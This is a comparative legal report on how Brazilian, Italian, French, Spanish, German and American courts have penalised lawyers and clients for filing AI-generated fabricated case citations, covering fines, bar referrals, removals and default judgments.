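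Toffoli's decision in the STF's *Reclamação 92.119 Amazonas* (2026) starts from ADI 2.652, a 2003 ruling. The old code exempted lawyers from the fine for contempt, and the STF's 2003 ruling extended the exemption to every lawyer who appears in court, including those employed by the state. Article 77, paragraph 6, of the current code states the same rule. The small claims judge had avoided it by citing articles 80 and 81, on bad faith, which contain no such exemption. Toffoli called this a subterfuge. He noted that the two articles appear in a section on the liability "of the parties". He also cited a 2009 decision in which the full STF had set aside a personal fine for bad faith on a federal attorney, who was neither a party nor an intervener. The STJ had read the old code similarly and required a separate lawsuit to decide whether a lawyer had caused damage.

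If this is right, a civil judge who finds a fabricated citation can fine the client and write to the OAB, but cannot fine the lawyer. However, Toffoli was sitting alone, and his order left room for an appeal. He also dealt with the general code, whereas the Cuiabá panel applied the labour code. That difference may not help the labour judges much, because the labour code's own article on bad faith, 793-A, lists the claimant, the defendant and the intervener but also omits lawyers. Both Cuiabá decisions came after Toffoli's, so the lawyers could invoke a recent STF ruling if they challenged their fines.

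The regional labour court for the interior of São Paulo (TRT-15) defended personal fines for lawyers in *Processo nº 0012320-04.2023.5.15.0109*, decided in August 2025. A lawyer had recruited a worker and persuaded him to bring a claim with no basis in fact or law, and the trial judge fined the lawyer 10%. On appeal, the lawyer argued that he was not a party and that any liability belonged in a separate action. The court replied that article 5 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires good faith from everyone who takes part in a case. It also held that the lawyer had used his client for his own illicit ends rather than truly representing him, like an outsider interfering in other people's dispute.

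This reasoning does not easily apply to fabricated citations. The court called the fine exceptional and justified it by solid proof of a fraudulent scheme, whereas a lawyer who copies five invented rulings from a chatbot is usually still trying to win the client's case. The Cuiabá decisions need a different justification, such as Barrionuevo's point that punishment should depend on fault. That is a good argument about fairness, but the wording of the statutes weighs against it.

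A client who has paid the fine can try to recover the money from the lawyer. Article 32 of the Statute of Advocacy makes lawyers liable for intentional or careless professional acts. It makes lawyer and client jointly liable for reckless litigation only if they colluded to harm the other side, and the collusion must be proved in a separate action. A second lawsuit over a fine of 2% or 3% will often cost the client more than it recovers.

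### Does carelessness count as bad faith?

Most of these lawyers seem to have been careless rather than dishonest, and "bad faith" ordinarily suggests dishonesty. Some Brazilian courts use the term that way. In TRT-2's *Processo 1000830-60.2022.5.02.0045* (2023), a dispute about an out-of-court settlement, a São Paulo labour appeal court held that the penalty for bad-faith litigation requires proof of a deliberate intention to harm the other side or a third party. Under that test, a lawyer who believed the invented precedents were real should not be penalised.

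The courts that have ruled on AI citations mostly reject this test. Regenold accepted that the errors in his case were consistent with uncritical use of AI, but said this "neither removes nor lessens" responsibility. Girardello described the lawyer's use of AI as negligent and still found serious disloyalty to the court. Zanin treated filing without any review as reckless in itself.

The text of article 80 gives them some support. An appeal counts as bad faith only if the party clearly intends delay, and misuse of the case requires an illegal purpose. The clause on reckless conduct has no such condition. If every kind of bad faith required intent to harm, the reference to intent in the clause on appeals would be redundant.

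Recklessness still requires more than an ordinary mistake, normally taking a serious risk that one knows about or plainly ought to know about. After several years of publicity about invented cases, a lawyer who files AI text in 2026 without opening a single decision fits this description fairly well, while one who writes "súmula" instead of "tema" does not. The number and type of errors help distinguish recklessness from an ordinary mistake, which is why Regenold stressed that his case did not involve an "isolated imprecision" and why Schietti gave so much weight to the fact that all 16 citations were flawed.

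Mendes was less careful about this line in the Tocantins opinion. He wrote that the lawyer had "deliberately" altered the STJ's thesis, but he also blamed the lawyer for using AI without due care. A lawyer who did not check the text probably did not know it was false, so the same evidence can hardly prove both intent and carelessness. The finding of carelessness is easier to defend, and it was enough for a referral.

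Barrionuevo's decision has a related weakness. Barrionuevo spared the worker because she could not have had the necessary intention, but did not show that her lawyer intended to deceive anyone, saying instead that he had probably reproduced AI output without checking it. Penalizing only the lawyer makes sense if recklessness is enough and only he was reckless, but it is harder to explain if the penalty requires intent.

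### How large are the fines?

In the fabricated citation cases where the reports give a percentage, the fines range from 2% to 9.9% of the value of the claim. Girardello's figure of 9.9% follows from article 81 and its labour equivalent, which require a fine of less than 10%. The company in the July case therefore asked for slightly more than the law allows.

The percentage is a poor guide to a fine's severity because the amount also depends on the value of the claim. In the São Paulo case, a 10% fine on a claim of R$23,728.06 came to about R$2,370. The Mato Grosso plaintiff was fined 3%, but if his claim had the same value as the decision he attacked, his fine came to about R$31,400, roughly thirteen times as much.

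The penalties also do not rise with the legal weight of the invented authority. The highest percentage fine for a fabricated citation involved ordinary rulings of a regional labour court, which are normally only persuasive. False wording for an STJ súmula contributed to a 3% fine, and the client who misquoted a binding súmula to the STF paid double court costs. The cases are few and went through different procedures, but they do not suggest that Brazilian judges punish most severely when the invented precedent would have bound them.

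### What the OAB does with a referral

The OAB had addressed AI before any of these decisions. Conselho Federal da OAB's *Recomendação N. 001/2024* (2024), published in the association's electronic gazette on 14 November 2024, offers guidelines for using generative AI in legal practice. As a recommendation, it does not create a new disciplinary offence, so Zanin's referral cited the Statute of Advocacy. The essay from IAB Nacional suggests another basis, which is that indiscriminate use of AI could amount to disloyal representation of the client and breach the duties of loyalty and good faith in the OAB's code of ethics.

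The responses to the 2026 referrals were preliminary. The Mato Grosso branch was to investigate the lawyer in the July labour case. The Tocantins branch asked the court for a copy of its decision and pointed to a national plan that includes courses on the proper use of AI. The Statute of Advocacy keeps disciplinary proceedings confidential until they end, so the public, including the client who paid the fine, may wait a long time to learn whether the lawyer faced any penalty.

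## How have other civil law courts treated lawyers who cite fabricated cases?

Courts in other civil law countries have responded differently to fabricated citations. In Italy, a panel in Florence excused false references in March 2025, but in February 2026 a judge in Syracuse ordered payments of about €16,000 in a case involving four invented quotations. The Brazilian dispute over whether the client or the lawyer should pay also arises in Italy, because the main Italian rule applies to the party. French courts had given only warnings by March 2026. Spain's Constitutional Court formally reprimanded a lawyer, while a German family court told one not to do it again.

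### Article 96 of the Italian code of civil procedure

Italian judges deal with abusive litigation (*lite temeraria*) under article 96 of the code of civil procedure. *La responsabilità aggravata dell'avvocato per l'utilizzo acritico e meccanico dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Barbieri, 2026) explains how the article's parts differ. Under the first paragraph, the winning side can claim damages from a loser who sued or defended in bad faith or with gross negligence. Bad faith means knowing one's case is unfounded, and gross negligence means failing to take the minimum care that would have revealed this. The winner must ask for damages and give at least a general account of the harm.

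The legislature added a third paragraph in 2009. When ruling on costs, the judge may "in every case" order the loser to pay the winner a sum that the judge considers fair. The winner does not have to request it or prove any harm. Under a fourth paragraph, in force since 2023, the loser must also pay €500 to €5,000 into a state fund for fines.

Judges have disagreed over whether "in every case" also removes the need for fault. The Joint Chambers of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil and criminal cases, required bad faith or gross negligence in 2018. In 2021 they held that an objective abuse of the proceedings was enough. Barbieri prefers requiring fault, which most decisions do, because an automatic penalty for losing would burden the constitutional right to go to court.

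Article 96 is directed at the losing party and does not mention the lawyer, much like the Brazilian provisions on bad faith. It therefore does not apply when a lawyer cites invented rulings in support of a good case and wins.

### Florence

The Florence case concerned T-shirts that used an artist's satirical cartoons without permission. A first judge had ordered measures against the producers but not against the shops, which said they had bought the shirts in good faith. The artist appealed, and only one of the remaining retailers mounted a defence. At the hearing on 21 January 2025, the artist pointed out that the rulings cited in that defence did not exist, and the judges gave both sides time to respond on that point alone.

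According to the order of the Tribunale di Firenze of 14 March 2025, the retailer's lawyer explained that a colleague in the office had searched for case law with ChatGPT without the lawyer's knowledge. ChatGPT had supplied case numbers for supposed Court of Cassation rulings on a buyer's state of mind when purchasing counterfeit goods, but the real rulings with those numbers had nothing to do with the subject. The retailer admitted that nobody had checked the results and asked the court to disregard the references. The artist asked for a penalty under article 96, arguing that the retailer had tried to influence the panel.

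The judges refused. They noted that the retailer had argued good faith from the start, that the first judge had accepted this, and that the citations merely supported that argument. In their view, the references were objectively not intended to influence the panel. The judges rejected the claim for damages under the first paragraph because the artist had not described any harm, even in general terms. They also declined to apply the third paragraph, which they linked to discouraging abuse of the proceedings.

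The retailer still lost the appeal. The panel held that good faith is no defence to an order to stop selling infringing goods, and it extended the order to the shops. Genuine rulings on the buyer's state of mind would therefore not have helped the retailer on that point, and the panel could disregard the false ones.

### Turin and Latina

Six months later, on 16 September 2025, a labour judge in Turin did apply article 96. A worker had contested a demand for unpaid social security contributions in a petition that stated it had been written "with the support of artificial intelligence". Its many objections included limitation, lack of jurisdiction and defective signatures. The judge described the petition as a set of abstract citations, mostly irrelevant and in no logical order, and found bad faith or at least gross negligence.

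Ogriseg (2025), in *Utilizzo di sistemi e modelli di Intelligenza Artificiale per finalità generali*, reports that some of the rulings cited in Turin did not exist, and argues that the judge could have reached the same result if the lawyer had written the petition without AI. The authorities had already served all the debt notices and begun enforcement several times, so the objections were plainly hopeless. The case shows that using AI does not excuse a bad petition, but it is weak evidence that a fabricated citation alone is enough for liability.

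In late September 2025, the court in Latina, south of Rome, issued several similar rulings in social security cases. The judge described the petitions in almost the same words the Turin judge had used a week earlier. One lawyer had filed hundreds of lawsuits from a template and failed to attend hearings to explain them. The judge inferred the use of AI from the poor quality of the writing and the lawyer's handling of the proceedings, such as filing notes the day after the court scheduled a hearing. Ogriseg objects that no evidence supported this inference. In the passages quoted by Ogriseg and Barbieri, the judge criticises irrelevant citations but does not identify an invented ruling, so the Latina rulings are better understood as a response to abusive mass litigation.

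The penalties were small. The Turin bar's presentation *Intelligenza Artificiale Trasparenza e Deontologia Forense* puts them at €500 in both Turin and Latina.

Commentators disagree about who had to pay. Ogriseg writes that the judge in Latina penalized the party, but Barbieri, commenting on one of the Latina rulings, writes that the judge penalized the lawyers. In that case the lawyers' authority to represent the claimant was defective, which might explain why the judge ordered them to pay personally. Without such a defect, the wording of article 96 suggests that the client pays.

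Two other Italian courts rejected claims under article 96 in the following weeks, according to *Difesa Giudiziale e Intelligenza Artificiale Generativa* (Basso and Carli, 2026). On 25 September 2025 a court in Rome rejected a claim that rested only on the allegation that the other side had written its document with AI. On 11 November a court in Prato did the same, reasoning that using AI is not wrong in itself and that poor drafting is not a ground for liability, whether a person or AI produced it. Neither ruling conflicts directly with the Turin decision, because an accusation of AI use is a much weaker complaint than proof of a hopeless claim or a false citation.

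### A referral to the Milan bar

On 21 October 2025 the regional administrative court for Lombardy, in Milan, took a different approach in the case of a student with a learning disorder who was challenging her school's decision to hold her back a year. Her lawyer cited rulings on other subjects, including town planning and recreational flying, and attributed principles to them that the judges did not recognise. When the judges asked for an explanation at the hearing, the lawyer said that AI-based search tools had produced incorrect results.

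The court rejected this excuse because a lawyer who signs a document takes responsibility for it, whether the lawyer, a colleague or an AI tool wrote it. By that reasoning, the lawyer in Florence who blamed a colleague's undisclosed search would also be responsible. The judges added that false references could skew the decision and forced the court and the opponents to do needless checking.

The court relied on article 88 of the code of civil procedure, which requires parties and their lawyers to act with loyalty and probity. If a lawyer breaches this duty, the judge must report the breach to the disciplinary authorities, so the court sent its judgment to the Milan bar association. Article 88 has two advantages over article 96, since it applies to the person who did the research and does not depend on who won the case.

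When *Strumenti d'intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità professionale nell'attività forense* (Pacini, 2026) went to press in July 2026, the national bar's database contained no completed disciplinary case about a lawyer's use of AI. Nine months is a short time for such proceedings, but a referral is unlikely to deter other lawyers if nobody can see its outcome.

The choice of disciplinary rule also affects what must be proved. Ogriseg lists several articles of the lawyers' code of conduct that might apply. The duty of truth in article 50 covers material that the lawyer knows to be false, so it does not cover a lawyer who believed a chatbot. The duties of competence and diligence fit better because a disciplinary board can find a breach without proving what the lawyer knew.

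### Syracuse

The most severe Italian decision with a published amount came from Syracuse, Sicily, on 20 February 2026. A company sought €165,000 in damages over the sublease of a sports centre. The Catania appeal court and the Court of Cassation had already ruled on the underlying dispute, and the company was trying to recover losses that earlier courts had declared inadmissible, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Quattro sentenze fantasma e un conto da 30.000 euro*.

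The false authority concerned two articles of the Civil Code. Article 38 makes people who act for an unincorporated association personally liable for the obligations they take on in its name. Article 1957 releases a guarantor if the creditor waits too long to pursue the debtor. The company needed to show that this time limit did not protect people liable under article 38, and its lawyer cited four Court of Cassation rulings, each with a passage in quotation marks.

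The judge, Alfredo Spitaleri, searched the Court of Cassation's database and found none of the quoted passages. Some of the rulings existed but dealt with different matters. The quotations were the clearest fabrication, although the case is often described as one of four fabricated rulings. Together, the quotations imitated a settled line of case law, but the real line of case law reached the opposite conclusion.

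Spitaleri attributed the passages to unchecked AI output after ruling out other causes. He reasoned that legal databases store real documents and do not write new ones, that a typing error could not produce whole passages, and that a lawyer was unlikely to risk a disciplinary penalty by forging them. Basso and Carli find this reasoning convincing but note that some legal databases now include AI features that generate summaries. They suggest that a lawyer who relied on an expensive professional database might deserve less blame than one who used a free chatbot. Either lawyer would still have a duty to open the ruling.

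Spitaleri found gross negligence. He wrote that courts can no longer tolerate such errors now that the technology is so widely understood, as they force the judge and the other side to check every citation. According to the Turin bar's presentation, he ordered the losing party to pay €14,103 to its opponent under the third paragraph of article 96 and €2,000 to the state fund under the fourth. The first sum equals the opponent's legal costs. If the loser also had to pay those costs as usual, the total is €30,206, which would explain why Il Sole 24 Ore reported more than €30,000.

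The €14,103 is about 8.5% of the amount claimed, close to Brazil's upper limit for bad-faith litigation. It is also unclear who paid, because Barbieri and Il Sole 24 Ore both say the lawyer was penalized, but article 96 refers to the losing party.

### What separates Florence from Syracuse

Harm explains only part of the difference. The artist in Florence lost the claim for damages because he had not described any harm. The opponent in Syracuse did not need to describe any, because Spitaleri used the third paragraph. But the Florence judges could also have used that paragraph and decided not to.

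Intent to deceive does not explain it either, because neither court found any, and Spitaleri expressly thought deliberate forgery unlikely. But the Florence judges considered whether the citations were meant to influence the decision, while Spitaleri considered whether the lawyer had taken the most basic care. On Spitaleri's approach, the Florence lawyer would have been in serious difficulty, since the retailer admitted that nobody had checked the research.

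The strength of the underlying case also differed. The Florence retailer's argument had already persuaded one judge, whereas settled case law ruled out the Syracuse company's claim. Pacini argues that the use of AI was a secondary consideration in the early Italian decisions, and that judges were more lenient when the false references formed part of a coherent defence. But the amounts awarded suggest that the fabrication itself influenced the Syracuse court, because the Turin claim was also hopeless and led to a penalty of only €500.

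Time matters mainly because it changes what counts as careless. A lawyer in early 2025 could more plausibly claim not to know that chatbots invent rulings, but by 2026 Spitaleri treated the risk as common knowledge. On the available evidence, the stricter standard of care and the weakness of the company's claim together explain the result better than time alone. A fabricated citation in a reasonable but losing case would better show how far the law has changed.

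### The Court of Cassation

Within a week of the Syracuse judgment, the Court of Cassation itself complained about AI errors. In an order of 27 February 2026, its Seventh Criminal Section found that the rulings cited in an appeal all existed but that none stated the principles attributed to them, which makes them misrepresented citations in this report's terms. The judges thought AI was the probable cause.

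The Third Criminal Section went further in judgment no. 23006 of 22 June 2026, holding that invented precedents justify a higher fine than an appeal that is merely vague or repetitive. Studio Cataldi's *L'utilizzo incontrollato dell'intelligenza artificiale al vaglio della Cassazione* explains that the case concerned a request to revoke a demolition order. When the Court of Cassation declares a criminal appeal inadmissible, article 616 of the code of criminal procedure lets it impose a fine and set the amount according to the reason for inadmissibility.

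According to Pacini, the factors the judges considered included the failure to verify the citations, the use of non-existent precedents to make a complaint look well supported, and the extra burden on a court whose job is to filter appeals and keep the case law consistent. The judges described invented case law as a sign of "qualified" fault, which is worse than an ordinary mistake. According to Negri's *Court of Cassation*, they added that the lawyer could have avoided the error simply by checking that each decision existed and that its number, section, date and summary were correct.

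This judgment comes from the top of the Italian court system, so it carries more weight than any of the trial court decisions, but it applies a rule for criminal appeals and does not settle how judges should read article 96. The problem of who pays also arises here. Negri describes the fine as one on the defence lawyer, but article 616 imposes it on the private party who brought the appeal, so a defendant could pay more because their lawyer relied on a chatbot.

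Trial judges have continued to object to fabricated citations. In August 2026, a judge in Lecco, north of Milan, criticised a lawyer for citing non-existent rulings in defence briefs, according to La Provincia Unica Tv's *L'intelligenza artificiale in tribunale* (2026).

Basso and Carli consider article 96 a poor remedy for fabricated citations. They argue that it deals only with the individual case, depends on the opponent noticing and complaining, and produces penalties too small for the damage done to the justice system. The article's first paragraph does depend on the opponent, but a judge can apply the third without a request. In Syracuse, it was the judge who searched for the rulings. Their stronger point is that the harm extends beyond the two parties, which is a reason to involve the body that supervises lawyers.

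### France

French judges have been much milder. *The Risks of Hallucinations and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the law firm Morgan Lewis dated 18 March 2026, found that no French court had yet sanctioned a lawyer for relying on hallucinated case law. The courts had only told lawyers to check their references.

The judicial tribunal in Périgueux, in south-western France, gave such a warning on 18 December 2025. It called for references found through search engines or AI to be checked in future to ensure they were not "hallucinations". Eleven days later, the administrative tribunal in Orléans addressed a similar warning specifically to the applicant's lawyer, who had cited case law without supplying copies. The Orléans warning covered references found "by any means whatsoever", so the judges did not have to establish that the lawyer had used AI. On 26 February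 2026, the administrative court of appeal in Bordeaux repeated the Orléans wording exactly in another case.

A warning of this kind has no financial or professional consequences by itself, but it can embarrass the lawyer and give a dissatisfied client evidence of carelessness. Morgan Lewis notes that French lawyers owe professional duties of competence, diligence and prudence. According to the French national bar's March 2026 guide, unverified AI content can also lead to disciplinary proceedings.

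Morgan Lewis contrasts the French position with that of the United States, where Rule 11 lets federal judges sanction lawyers. French judges can also impose fines. Article 32-1 of the code of civil procedure allows a fine of up to €10,000 against a person who litigates abusively or to cause delay, and administrative judges can impose a similar fine for an abusive petition. But these rules target people who misuse the courts, and a careless citation in an otherwise genuine case does not clearly qualify. Italian judges face similar doubt about whether a careless citation is "abuse", but they can rely on gross negligence, which article 96 of the Italian code of civil procedure expressly mentions.

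People without a lawyer have also filed AI-written documents in France, especially in the administrative courts, where representation is not always compulsory. In December 2025 the administrative tribunal in Grenoble called a generative AI tool "totally unsuitable" for drafting a petition, but did not hold its use against the applicant. In January 2026 the tribunal in Rennes rejected two AI-written claims on grounds that apply to any claim, one because it lacked the necessary detail and the other because the applicant had gone to the wrong court.

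### Spain

Two Spanish decisions from September 2024 predate all the Italian ones. On 4 September the High Court of Justice of Navarre considered a criminal complaint in which a lawyer had cited Colombia's criminal code as if it applied in Spain. The lawyer blamed careless use of ChatGPT and apologised at once. The court had opened separate proceedings to decide whether this was bad faith or an abuse of process, but closed them without a penalty, giving weight to the apology and the novelty of the technology. The lawyer had misrepresented a real source, so a Spanish judge could spot the error without searching for a missing precedent.

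Spain's Constitutional Court was less forgiving later that month. A lawyer from Barcelona had filed an *amparo* appeal, which asks the court to protect a fundamental right, and had supported it with 19 passages presented as literal quotations from the court's judgments. None was genuine. The lawyer blamed a problem with a database. The court replied that it did not matter whether the quotations came from AI, a database or the lawyer's own invention, because lawyers must check what they file.

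The judges treated the false quotations as a lack of respect for the court. They gave the lawyer a formal reprimand, the lightest penalty available, and informed the Barcelona bar association so that it could consider disciplinary action. Spanish law allows courts to impose such penalties, which also include fines, directly on the lawyer, so the client was not penalized for the lawyer's research. On this legal basis, the judges also did not have to decide whether the appeal itself was abusive.

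The Constitutional Court could spot the fabrication more easily than most courts could, since its members and staff know its case law. Its reprimand was mild given the authority of its decisions, which Spanish judges must follow when interpreting the law. The Court of Cassation rulings in the Syracuse case were only persuasive, yet the false quotations there led to the larger penalty.

### Germany

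On 2 July 2025 the local court in Cologne, the Amtsgericht Köln, found invented court decisions and legal literature in a lawyer's submission in a family case. The judge concluded that the lawyer had apparently used AI to generate them and told the lawyer not to do so again. The decision does not impose a fine.

The judge relied on section 43a of the Federal Lawyers' Act (BRAO), which forbids lawyers to spread untruths knowingly. The knowledge requirement creates the same difficulty as Italy's duty of truth, since a careless lawyer may not have known that the rulings were false. A lawyer who repeats the citation after a judge or an opponent has pointed out the error can no longer claim ignorance.

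German judges have little direct power to punish a lawyer who files an invented ruling. As in Brazil, the duty of truth in the code of civil procedure covers facts but not precedents. Fines for disorder in the courtroom do not apply to lawyers. The losing client normally pays the costs and may then have a claim for damages against the lawyer. The judge can rebuke the lawyer in the judgment, but the main option beyond that is to inform the regional bar, which supervises its members and can start disciplinary action.

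### Differences within civil law

Responses vary partly because countries give their judges different powers. A Spanish court can penalize the lawyer directly, an Italian court can order the loser to pay and must report disloyal conduct to the bar, and a German court must leave most of the matter to the profession. But these powers do not explain all of the variation. The judges in Florence and Syracuse could both apply article 96, and French judges can impose fines for abuse but had not used them against lawyers over false citations.

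The stricter Italian decisions also give a reason to doubt that fabricated citations matter less where the judge is expected to know the law. The judges in Milan and Syracuse looked up the law themselves, and the false references did not mislead them. But they objected partly because they had to do this checking.

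## How have common law courts treated lawyers and litigants who cite fabricated cases?

Courts in common law countries can usually penalize a lawyer directly for signing a filing that contains a false citation. In the United States, the first penalties were mostly fines of a few thousand dollars. Since mid-2025, some judges have removed lawyers from cases, suspended them or decided the case against their clients, though courts still impose small fines. A lawyer's honesty after someone finds the error can affect the penalty more than the number of invented cases.

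### The powers of American judges

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most documents that lawyers and parties file in federal trial courts. Whoever signs one certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The test is objective and does not require bad faith, as the Northern District of Alabama explained in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). A lawyer who sincerely trusted a chatbot therefore breaks the rule if a reasonable lawyer would have checked. The judge can penalize the lawyer, the firm or the party responsible, but only as far as necessary to deter similar conduct.

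Rule 11 does not apply to appeals or to motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. An opponent who asks for a sanction must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the document. A judge can impose a sanction without such a request, but some appeal courts then require conduct worse than carelessness. The rule also forbids judges to fine a represented client for a baseless legal argument, whereas Brazilian judges often fine the client.

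Judges also have an inherent power, independent of any written rule, to punish abuse of the court process. The Supreme Court described it in *Chambers v. NASCO*, which the self-represented plaintiff in Colorado misquoted. Judges can use it to impose penalties as severe as dismissing the lawsuit, but they must find bad faith or something equivalent. In the Eleventh Circuit, which includes Alabama, ordinary recklessness is not enough. Federal appeal courts can separately discipline lawyers for "conduct unbecoming a member of the court's bar".

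A court can stop a lawyer from appearing before it, but the authorities that license lawyers in each state decide whether the lawyer may keep practising. They apply rules on competence, diligence, supervision and honesty towards courts. A lawyer disciplined in one state can also be disciplined in another. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) describes a lawyer whom a federal court in Texas reprimanded for filing an AI-written brief that nobody had reviewed. A New York appeal court then publicly censured the same lawyer, partly for failing to supervise the associate who drafted the brief.

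### From Mata to Johnson v. Dunn

In *Mata*, the 2023 case about the invented "Varghese" decision, Castel imposed a single penalty of $5,000 on the passenger's two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to each judge falsely named as the author of an opinion. He found bad faith largely because of what the lawyers did after the airline questioned the cases. When he ordered them to produce the decisions, they filed texts that ChatGPT had written. Castel said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem then.

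Other judges imposed similar fines. Two years later, Judge Anna Manasco of the Northern District of Alabama reviewed their rulings and cited fines from $500 to $5,000, as well as one order to pay $31,100 towards an opponent's fees and costs. She wrote that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, "there would not be so many cases to cite", and decided that this approach had failed.

In the case before her, a prisoner was suing the former head of Alabama's prison system. A partner at Butler Snow, the law firm representing the former official, had used ChatGPT to find support for two routine points about discovery and added the results to two motions without checking them. The lawyer who signed and filed the motions read the additions only for typing errors and grammar. The head of the practice group, whose name was also on the motions, did not check the citations either. The prisoner's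 lawyers found five false citations.

Rule 11 did not apply because these were discovery motions. Manasco also doubted that Alabama's professional rule on honesty towards courts covered the case, since it prohibits only false statements made knowingly. She therefore relied on her inherent power to sanction the lawyers. She found that all three had shown such disregard for the truth that their conduct was equivalent to bad faith, although two of them had not known that anyone had used AI.

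Judge Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to give her order to their clients, the opposing lawyers and the judge in every other case they were handling. She released the firm without a penalty because it had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required them to verify its output. The firm argued that real decisions supported the same legal points, but Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and gave the argument no weight.

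Manasco's argument about deterrence is weaker than her criticism of the lawyers. The number of cases could rise because more lawyers use AI or because judges look harder for errors, even if fines deter some people. There is also no evidence yet that removal works better. She also reasoned that a fine would have changed little in this case, because Alabama's Attorney General still wanted the practice group's head as his lawyer after learning of the false citations.

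In December 2025, a federal judge in Mississippi removed three lawyers from an age discrimination case after a junior associate used an AI tool to draft at least ten filings with false content, according to the New York State Bar Association. In June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from a Mississippi fee dispute in which both sides had cited invented authorities, and barred two of them from the district's federal courts for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

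### When the client loses the case

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Joanne Couvrette accused her brothers of tricking their mother into giving up an Oregon winery and sought $12 million. Over five months, her side filed three briefs containing 15 invented cases and eight false quotations. After the brothers' lawyers pointed these out, her lead lawyer removed the false material and refiled the argument without explanation. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

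In December 2025 Clarke struck out the briefs and permanently dismissed Couvrette's claims. He also fined the lead lawyer $15,500 using a formula from Oregon's appeals court, as NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) explains. The formula charges $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each false quotation. The brothers could also recover their legal fees, and in March 2026 Clarke set the fees and costs at $94,704.38. He ordered a local lawyer to pay 15%, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026), and the lead lawyer to pay the rest. As of June 2026 the New York State Bar Association believed this was the largest sum a court had imposed over fabricated citations.

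The dismissal depended partly on Couvrette's own role. The brothers described her as a frequent self-represented litigant who had probably used AI to write the briefs. Neither she nor her lawyer offered evidence to the contrary, and Clarke held their silence against them. Silence is weaker evidence than direct proof, but she had several chances to answer.

A New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, ended in a similar way, though there was less reason to blame the client. In June 2025 Affable's lawyer filed a brief that Judge Failla described as "peppered with false citations". He filed more in his response to her order to explain himself and in a later brief. The lawyer minimised the problem by saying that only 14 of 60 citations were false. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that he sometimes claimed full responsibility, but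 Failla was not persuaded.

In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a decision on the merits of its defence. She also told the plaintiffs to apply for legal fees, which the lawyer rather than Affable would have to pay. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) quotes her as writing that the lawyer had given "many answers, only a few of which were true", and suggests that Affable's remedy would presumably be to sue him for malpractice.

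American courts generally hold clients to what their chosen lawyers do, and Rule 11 protects clients from fines but not from losing their case. A default judgment can cost a company far more than the fines Brazilian courts impose on clients. In Alabama, however, Manasco declined to penalize the former official because he had not known what his lawyers were doing. In 2026, a majority of the Supreme Court of Alabama dismissed an appeal because of extensive false citations, but other justices thought the penalties too harsh.

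### Candour after the error comes to light

Three federal appeal decisions from 2026 show how much a lawyer's explanation can affect the result.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), a law firm appealed an order to pay about $33,000 for suing two companies without investigating its client's claims. Judge Elrod wrote for the Fifth Circuit that the firm's reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. The firm won the appeal, but the judges asked the lawyer who signed the brief how she had checked it.

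She replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. Pressed for details, she named several free legal websites and two AI products. The judges searched the summaries on the free sites and found none of the false quotations. The lawyer then admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges did not believe her and fined her $2,500. Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had accepted responsibility. The fine was still half the penalty in *Mata*, and the Oregon formula would have produced $16,000 for the false quotations alone.

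The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) involved fewer invented cases but more persistent dishonesty. Two immigration lawyers representing a family seeking asylum filed an opening brief that cited "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", neither of which exists, and falsely quoted two real decisions. The lawyer who had signed the brief later called the invented cases "typographical errors" and asked to replace them with *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Those decisions are real, but they have different report numbers from the ones cited and did not support the brief's points.

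At the hearing, his colleague said three times that nobody had used AI. When questioned further, he conceded that someone might have. He also revealed that an unlicensed law graduate had written the brief and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases it cited. The family still won their appeal. The court then asked the two lawyers to explain why it should not discipline them. They accepted that AI had probably caused the errors, but maintained that they had honestly believed a typing mistake was to blame. The judges inferred from the implausible replacements that the lawyers had known this was not the cause and were trying to hide the source of the errors.

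In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. For two years, every lawyer at their firm must state under penalty of perjury whether AI helped write a filing. The judges said a lighter penalty might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first tried to correct their brief. They also said that a lawyer correcting a false citation must immediately tell the court and the opponent that it is false, describe what is wrong with it and disclose how it got into the document. Quietly replacing an invented case with a real one leaves the earlier false statement uncorrected.

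A prompt admission sometimes avoids a penalty. In the same Oregon federal court that decided *Couvrette*, a law firm admitted that a brief contained two invented cases and voluntarily took corrective steps, which satisfied the court, according to NWSidebar. In Delaware, a federal judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

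However, lawyers who admit their errors can still face serious consequences. In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit considered two briefs by a lawyer paid by the state to represent a man in a drug case (*United States v. Farris*, 2026). One brief had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results", after the AI tool of the legal database Westlaw. The judges found three false quotations and two real decisions whose holdings the lawyer had misrepresented. He admitted everything when they asked, and he had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice. The judges thanked him for his candour, but replaced him, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

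Removing the lawyer also protected the defendant, whose replacement lawyer could file new briefs. The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* had also confessed within days and were still removed from the case, but their remorse and two reviews that found no problems in their other filings helped persuade Manasco not to suspend them. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that the Tenth Circuit also sanctioned a lawyer who admitted that ChatGPT had supplied seven invented cases.

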